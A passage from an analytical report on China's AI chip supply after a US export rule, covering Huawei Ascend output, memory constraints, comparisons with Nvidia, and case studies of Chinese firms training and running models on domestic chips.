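| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

About 43 per cent of this computing power depends on foreign HBM, and only about 14 per cent comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei would therefore need new sources of memory for much of its production just to match its 2026 output in 2027. The smuggling figures are especially uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

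Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch AI. It also expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips would have the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, about 26 times that of Huawei's.

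Much less is known about the other Chinese designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips. If so, Cambricon and the others together would add about 220,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, for a national total of 1.1 million. This is hard to reconcile with the domestic supply of 3.5 million chips that China Money Network reported in October. If all of those were Chinese-made, the other designers would have to supply about 2 million chips averaging a ninth of an H100 each. Some may be small chips for running models, or the 3.5 million may include imports.

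### Performance per chip

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000. This is half the TPP of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Newer Nvidia chips are much faster, especially in 4-bit calculations, which developers increasingly use to run models.

| Chip | Availability | 4-bit operations a second | Basis |
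|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2,000 trillion | Huawei's specification |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 4,000 trillion | Huawei's plan to double performance |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8,000 trillion | Huawei's plan to double it again |
| Nvidia B300 | Now shipping | 13,500 trillion | Nvidia's specification |
| Nvidia Rubin | From late 2026 | About 35,000 trillion | Calculated from Epoch AI's comparison |

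Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow in 2027, when its Rubin chip would be about 17.5 times as fast as the 950. If Huawei releases the 960 on time and it is twice as fast as the 950, the lead will fall to about nine times.

Huawei does better on memory speed. The 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second, about the same as the H100 and half as much as the B300. Memory speed matters most when a model is generating its answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. The cheaper 950PR has the same processor but moves only 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei designed it for the earlier stage, when the model processes the user's text, which takes more calculation for each piece of data.

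The 950DT's lower price also narrows the gap with Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, so the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar and roughly the same memory speed per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent because components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI's assumed price predates the increase, the B300 now offers more than five times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar.

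### Larger clusters

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, is supposed to link up to 8,192. Nvidia's standard cabinet links 72. On paper, a full SuperPoD can perform about 17 times as many 4-bit operations as a cabinet of 72 B300s, but it uses 114 times as many chips.

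The number of linked chips is a poor guide to how useful the system is. In Nvidia's cabinet, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when they are all sending at once. Huawei cannot do this with the 8,192 chips in its SuperPoD. It connects them in groups of 64, joins 16 groups into a unit of 1,024, and then joins eight of these units. Data crossing the system shares connections with other traffic and may be delayed. The SuperPoD can still work well if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how often this happens.

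In September, Huawei's rotating chairman David Wang said the company had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers. He also said its largest clusters could support up to one million processors, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). These are company claims, and Wang did not name the customers or say how many chips each system contained. The million-processor figure is the design's maximum. At Epoch AI's estimated production rate, a cluster that size would use about eight months of Huawei's entire output.

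### Plans for 2027 and later

Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. It has not published how many it will make, so forecasts of next year's output depend on outsiders' assumptions.

The most optimistic forecasts come from stock market investors. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites a fund manager who said investors expect monthly capacity for the 950 and 960 to rise from tens of thousands of chips to more than 100,000, or even several hundred thousand. Producing 100,000 a month would only slightly exceed Epoch AI's estimate for the 950 in 2026. At 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year, Huawei would need far more memory than CXMT now produces.

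The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which supports the US controls, calculates that Huawei would produce about 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even on the deliberately generous assumption that it makes 4 million chips that year. That is down from an estimated 4 per cent in 2026, although Huawei would make twice as many chips, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

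Epoch AI is more pessimistic about how many chips Huawei can make. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could reach about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei would raise that share to about 11 per cent, but it would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

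Memory should become less of a constraint as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. But Chinese factories could solve much of the memory problem and still be far behind, because Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7 to 9 times over the same period.

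Huawei's answer is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors in the same area. It is using the method in phone chips first because they are small and produce little heat. The first Ascend chip with folded circuits is due in 2030. Until then, Huawei will have to get most of its promised improvements from larger dies or more dies in each package.

### Chinese designers that relied on foreign foundries

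The remote-access rule also worsened China's shortage by giving foreign foundries fewer ways to clear Chinese designers' chips. In response, TSMC halted some orders for chips made with 16-nanometre and finer processes unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

Most Chinese designers will now have to use TSMC's older 28-nanometre and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. These processes make much larger transistors, so a die of the same size can do far less. A designer could still make a simple chip for a camera or household appliance, but not a strong competitor to Nvidia's chips.

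The restrictions also affect products that have little to do with AI. Morales (2026) notes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old and that companies use them for phone, television and car chips. A foundry can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge how powerful such a chip is. BIS has some reason to distrust those specifications. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, in breach of the controls.

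Three of the smaller AI chip designers tried to reassure investors after the rule came out:

- Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese alternatives or its own. Washington had put it on the Entity List in 2023, so it had lost access to TSMC long before.
- Iluvatar CoreX said on 20 November that its production was normal and that it had several Chinese supply-chain partners. This does not rule out continued use of foreign suppliers.
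- Enflame said the same day that it had plenty of orders and was working with Chinese partners to develop data-centre chips with a domestic supply chain. The wording leaves open how many of its current chips come from abroad.

An industry analyst told Yicai Global that chip designers with enough orders might still have to reconsider when they could get manufacturing capacity, and how much (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026). Moving to a new foundry is also slow, because engineers usually have to adapt the design to its process and test it again.

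The move to Chinese suppliers does not by itself give China more chips. If Enflame moves an order from abroad to SMIC, it competes with Huawei and Cambricon for the same production lines and the same HBM. Epoch AI already expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028 as other designers expand. The foundry provision could speed up that decline, or it could leave the smaller companies without memory if CXMT prioritises Huawei.

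### State policy before November 2026

The Chinese government was pushing companies towards Chinese chips well before the remote-access rule. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

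Chinese officials applied a similar policy to the H200 after Washington allowed its sale. By the spring, shipments were in what Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) called "regulatory limbo", and Chinese companies were ordering more from Huawei. Beijing later allowed some purchases but was still holding back a large shipment in early November.

The government also pays for part of the shift to Chinese chips. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), invests in chip factories and their suppliers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several local governments had offered electricity discounts of up to 50% to data centres that use Chinese chips.

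These policies helped create a market for Chinese chips. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. By June 2026 Huawei and other Chinese companies were overtaking it, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The November rule came too late to explain this change. Beijing does not appear to have announced any major new purchasing order or chip fund in the weeks after the rule. Another instruction to buy Chinese would achieve little, because customers were already waiting a year for chips.

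### Budgets and share prices since the rule

The clearest response since November has come from companies. Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). The companies have not decided how much to move because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. None of them commented.

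Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips next year and may move up to half of that budget elsewhere. It is likely to buy more from Enflame, which it has invested in, though one source expects Huawei to remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

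If Tencent spent about $2.2 billion (half of its 30 billion yuan) on Ascend 950DTs at Epoch AI's assumed price, it would get about 110,000, or a third of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Together, these two customers could use most of a year's production at the 2026 rate, before Alibaba or ByteDance bought any.

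The sources told Reuters that Chinese production could not keep up with demand, and three of them expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. One said Tencent's overall spending would fall in 2027. So some of the money that companies had planned to spend on Nvidia will probably go unspent instead of going to Chinese chipmakers.

Shares in the chip designers Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads fell after the rule, while shares in several companies that help make chips later rose. On 25 November, all the designers but Moore Threads reached their lowest share prices since listing, and they recovered slightly the next day. On 30 November, shares in the packaging company SJ Semiconductor, the packaging materials supplier HHCK and the equipment maker Circuit Fabology each rose by 20 per cent, the daily limit. Huafeng Technology, which supplies connectors for Ascend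 systems, also rose by the limit that day. All of these suppliers except Huafeng rose slightly again on 1 December.

This pattern makes sense if manufacturing capacity is scarcer than good designs. A packaging company benefits whichever designer wins the orders, while a designer that cannot get a foundry to make its chips may have nothing to sell. Leading model developers had said they would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, the Chinese brokerage Orient Securities reported, according to Yicai Global. But the share prices reflect hopes about future orders and do not show that production has risen.

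### Domestic output compared with lost rentals

The three cases below give a rough estimate of how much of the rented computing power Chinese factories could replace in 2027. Each compares the chips China might make with the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that IFP expected Chinese companies to be renting by the end of that year.

- The low case counts only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. It assumes steady growth from about 120,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 to 1 million in 2028, which gives about 560,000 in 2027.
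- The middle case adds another 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory, the same number as in 2026.
- The high case uses the Council on Foreign Relations' assumption of 4 million Huawei chips, each as powerful as a 950.

In every case, Huawei provides 80 per cent of the Chinese total, and the other designers provide the rest.

| Case | Chinese output in 2027 (H100 equivalents) | Compared with 2.8 million rented |
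|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 million | 25% |
| Middle | 1.2 million | 42% |
| High | 2.5 million | 90% |

These percentages are too favourable to China, because its companies were going to use most of these chips anyway. IFP expected Chinese designs to provide about 35 per cent of China's computing power at the end of 2027, or 3.1 million H100 equivalents. In the middle case, Chinese chips made from 2025 to 2027 would total roughly that amount. IFP's forecast therefore already includes the chips made in the middle case, and only production above that level could replace lost rentals.

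To replace all the lost rentals, Chinese factories would have to produce about 4 million H100 equivalents in 2027, nearly four times as many as in 2026. Even the high case would replace less than half of the lost rentals. If BIS licensed half the rentals, the high case would almost cover the rest, but Huawei would first have to get enough memory for 4 million chips. The 950PRs would also be a poor substitute for rented chips that companies use for training, because Huawei designed them for running finished models.

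## Training and running AI models on Chinese chips

A Chinese company that stops renting Nvidia chips also loses the software its engineers know. To train a large model on Chinese chips, it has to replace that software and keep thousands of linked chips working together for weeks. A few Chinese developers report having done this, though most have disclosed little about how. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier, and DeepSeek already does it for paying customers.

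### Why training is hard to move

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. AI developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made routines for steps like multiplying large tables of numbers. On Nvidia chips, those routines rely on CUDA, and engineers have been tuning them for almost two decades. Engineers have to write equivalents for Ascend chips. A missing routine stops the program, and a slow one leaves the chip idle part of the time, whatever its rated speed. Most software for running large models was tuned for CUDA, so teams using Ascend spent a lot of time adapting it for little return, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026).

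Training also becomes harder as more chips are linked, because they exchange results after every step and all have to wait for the slowest. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, notes that one failed component can halt the whole run. If each chip broke down once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have a breakdown about every five hours, and a cluster of 50,000 about every 53 minutes.

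Companies can train models without Nvidia chips, but it takes experience. Google lost only about 7 per cent of its training progress on Gemini 2.5 to faults and recovery, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), but it had already developed several generations of its own chips. Meta had more trouble when it added AMD chips to a fleet that had been all Nvidia. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes memory faults and silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong answer without warning. Meta has since more than halved the failure rate from its peak, and models trained on the two brands now come out almost identical. Chinese companies have to do the same kind of work with chips that are much harder to get.

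A company running a finished model has less to fear from breakdowns. If one small group of chips fails, the others keep answering users.

The cases below differ in how much of the work developers did on Chinese chips. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and complete tasks.

| Developer and model | Chinese chips | Stages reported on them |
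|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pretraining; media reports say all stages |
| Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | About 50,000, maker not named | All training, and running the model |
| ByteDance, Seed-OSS | Not named | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash | Ascend 950 | Running the model |
| MiniMax, M4 | Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's T-Head M890 | Running the model, including for post-training |

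### China Telecom's Xing 4

*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from the state-owned carrier China Telecom, is the most detailed published account of training AI models on Chinese chips. The largest model it describes has 285 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the calculation needed. The model was pretrained on 8,192 chips, which together have roughly the computing power of 6,500 H100s, based on Epoch AI's figures. That is more than eight times the computing power a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese customers without a US licence.

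The engineers designed the model to suit the chip. The 910C is good at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at other calculations and at moving data in and out of memory. Every layer of a model adds some of this slower work, so they chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones. The amount of text processed in a given time during training rose by about 10 per cent.

They also changed how the chips share the work. Developers often divide a large model's layers among groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line. Later stations wait at the start of each batch and earlier ones wait at the end. If there are *p* stations and the batch is split into *m* parts, the idle share is:

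(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four stations and eight parts, each station is idle for 3/11 of the time, or about 27 per cent. China Telecom replaced the assembly line with a system in which each chip stores a fraction of every layer and collects the rest from its neighbours just before it needs it. In a test on 1,024 chips, this cut the time for one training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. The team then stopped chips from duplicating one another's calculations when they updated the model, which cut the time to 28.9 seconds.

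Ordinary processors send work to the AI chips. Reserving some of these processors for training also raised throughput, by 1–2 per cent on 512 AI chips and by 5–10 per cent on 8,192. The engineers think the gain was larger on the bigger cluster because one late processor can hold up many others.

*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Chi and Xu, 2026), puts the overall gain at 15–30 per cent. It gives no baseline, and the technical report has no overall figure. But the drop from 36.4 to 28.9 seconds means about 26 per cent more work in the same time, so the range is plausible. The range measures progress from China Telecom's own starting point and does not show how the cluster compares with Nvidia's.

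The report also leaves out how much text the team used, how long pretraining took, how often chips failed and which chips the team used for post-training. In late November, China Telecom livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips for three days. This is some evidence that the cluster works, but three days is a small part of a long training run.

The report has no scores for the quality of the model's answers. On the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, Xing4.1-Preview came joint third for agent tasks, in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, and third for coding, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The rivals it names are Tencent's Hy3 and a DeepSeek model, so these rankings are little help in measuring the gap with current American models. China Telecom is now training models with more than a trillion parameters on Ascend chips.

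### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. At the time, it was the largest model trained entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026).

Meituan has not named the chipmaker. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes the 50,000-chip figure to a company statement, but the newsletter writer xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, found no total in Meituan's official material. Based on clues about the chips' memory and network speed, many observers think they were Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, but neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed this. Meituan has since released the model's weights,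 so anyone can test its abilities, but the weights do not show which chips trained it.

Meituan says that pretraining its LongCat-2.0 model covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days", and that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Two million accelerator-days would be 40 days on 50,000 chips.

These figures allow a rough check on efficiency. Developers commonly estimate the calculation in training as six operations per active parameter per token:

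6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

H100s working at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would need about 300,000 chip-days for this. Meituan used at least seven times as many, though the 910C is only about a fifth slower than the H100. Meituan's chips may have been idle much of the time, or the company may have counted each chip's two dies separately or included experiments in its total. The 300,000 estimate also leaves out the extra computation that very long texts require.

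| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 79.9 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (advanced science) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |

In Meituan's table, LongCat-2.0 was close to GPT-5.5 in coding but clearly behind Opus 4.8. Meituan tested its own model and took most of the American models' scores from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which the table does not cover.

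### ByteDance's Seed-OSS

Chi and Xu report that ByteDance's research division has confirmed that it pretrained its Seed-OSS series of open models on Chinese chips. They do not say which chips it used or how many, how large the models are, where post-training took place or how the models compare with American ones. ByteDance described the work as experience for later, larger training runs, which suggests that it has not yet trained its biggest models on Chinese chips.

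Alibaba may be further along. It is training its next Qwen model on chips from its T-Head unit, according to a 19 November headline listed with 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026).

### DeepSeek's service on Ascend

DeepSeek provides the best evidence that Chinese chips are in everyday use. In October it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the version that runs V4.1 Flash for customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, so other companies can now copy its methods.

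DeepSeek also published operating figures. Users' inputs averaged about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Half the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second. At off-peak prices, each chip earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that the figures cover only two hours on 1 December.

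At that rate, a $20,000 Ascend 950DT would earn back its price in about seven weeks of continuous use, or about eleven weeks if the price were 60 per cent higher. This excludes electricity, buildings and staff, and few services are equally busy all day. In October, DeepSeek had reported off-peak revenue of $38 an hour for each graphics processor, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). The Ascend chips earned a little under half as much, though the two figures may reflect different models, prices and workloads.

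The December figures measure speed and revenue, not how good the answers are compared with those of American models. They also don't show what share of DeepSeek's users the Ascend chips serve or which chips were used to train V4.1 Flash.

In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), another team reports fine-tuning a related model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 128 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and completing all 800 steps without a numerical failure. The run processed at most 840 million tokens, while Meituan's pretraining processed about 40,000 times as many.

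### MindSpore, FlagOS and other alternatives to CUDA

Huawei's main alternative to Nvidia's software is MindSpore, a framework for building and training models that works closely with its Ascend chips. China Telecom used it for Xing 4. A team moving from PyTorch has to convert its training programs and check that they still give the same results. The team also becomes more dependent on Huawei, whose chips are already scarce.

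FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is supposed to let developers write a program once and run it on many brands of chip. Chi and Xu report that it supports 35 chips from 21 makers and that engineers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. This could help customers combine whatever chips they can buy. But the reported figures do not include speeds, and a model that runs on a chip may still run slowly.

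Huawei has also added a plug-in system to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. Huawei engineer Hu Ting compared it to "a universal socket" that connects different chips to the same software. The project already lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems, according to Tao. Tools like this are most useful for running models, because training also needs routines to adjust the model, coordinate thousands of chips and recover from faults.

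### MiniMax and the shortage of compute

The start-up MiniMax released its M4 model in early December. Chi and Xu report that its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 points out of 100 and told an audience in Shanghai that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on building it.

M4 is still one of the best Chinese models. The reviewer 有机大橘子 (2026) reports in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* that M4 scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranking twelfth overall and tying with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model. In the reviewer's own tests, M4 built a better skiing game than OpenAI's Sol but a worse one than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It often took ten minutes or more to make a web page.

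MiniMax (2026) names limited high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a main obstacle in the project. A model stores information about earlier text in HBM while it writes, and long conversations can fill this memory. MiniMax redesigned M4 to store a quarter as much per token, then moved most of the stored data to ordinary solid-state drives. The software predicts which data the model will need and loads it while the chip is working on the previous layer.

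MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT produces three times as much output as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 when both run at 100 tokens a second, even though the 950DT is much slower and has half as much memory. But the comparison uses different models, so it shows the value of MiniMax's design more than the quality of Huawei's chip. Running Kimi K3.1 on both chips would be a fairer test of the hardware.

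The redesign also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is much like running the model for users, so chips that are good at running models can do it. MiniMax spends 30–40 per cent of its research compute on reinforcement learning and evaluation. The company does not describe using the Huawei and T-Head chips for M4's pretraining.

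To achieve these savings, MiniMax rebuilt about 80 per cent of its technical infrastructure in a year and put the whole company to work on language models after its previous model disappointed, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax"重生故事* (2026).

### Replacing rented Nvidia chips

The supply of Chinese chips is now a bigger obstacle to their everyday use in China than software. DeepSeek and MiniMax have shown that Huawei's newest chips can run large models at useful speeds, and DeepSeek's code should make it easier for others to switch to them. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted by Tao, thinks Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle many of the tasks Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 for.

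Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, though Meituan has apparently done it at scale. If its 50,000 chips were 910Cs, they equal about 12 per cent of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Tencent would need about 126,000 910Cs, or 29 per cent of that expected output, to match the 100,000 chips it agreed to lease from Oracle if those were all H100s, and more if they included newer Nvidia chips. The 910C also depends on stockpiled foreign memory.

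The largest models would need longer runs or bigger clusters. Anthropic has said that it trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 有机大橘子. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about ten times as large as LongCat-2.0's and, at the rate Meituan reported, would take 50,000 chips at least 400 days. Better software could shorten this considerably, because Meituan's chips seem to have run far below their maximum speed.

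Few companies can switch to Chinese chips before their existing rentals need American licences in February. China Telecom had already trained earlier models on Ascend, and MiniMax's rebuilding took a year. A developer that relied on Nvidia chips in Malaysia until November would have to convert its software while it waited for Chinese chips, in some cases for more than a year. It could move its customer service and some reinforcement learning to Chinese chips first and save any remaining Nvidia chips for pretraining.
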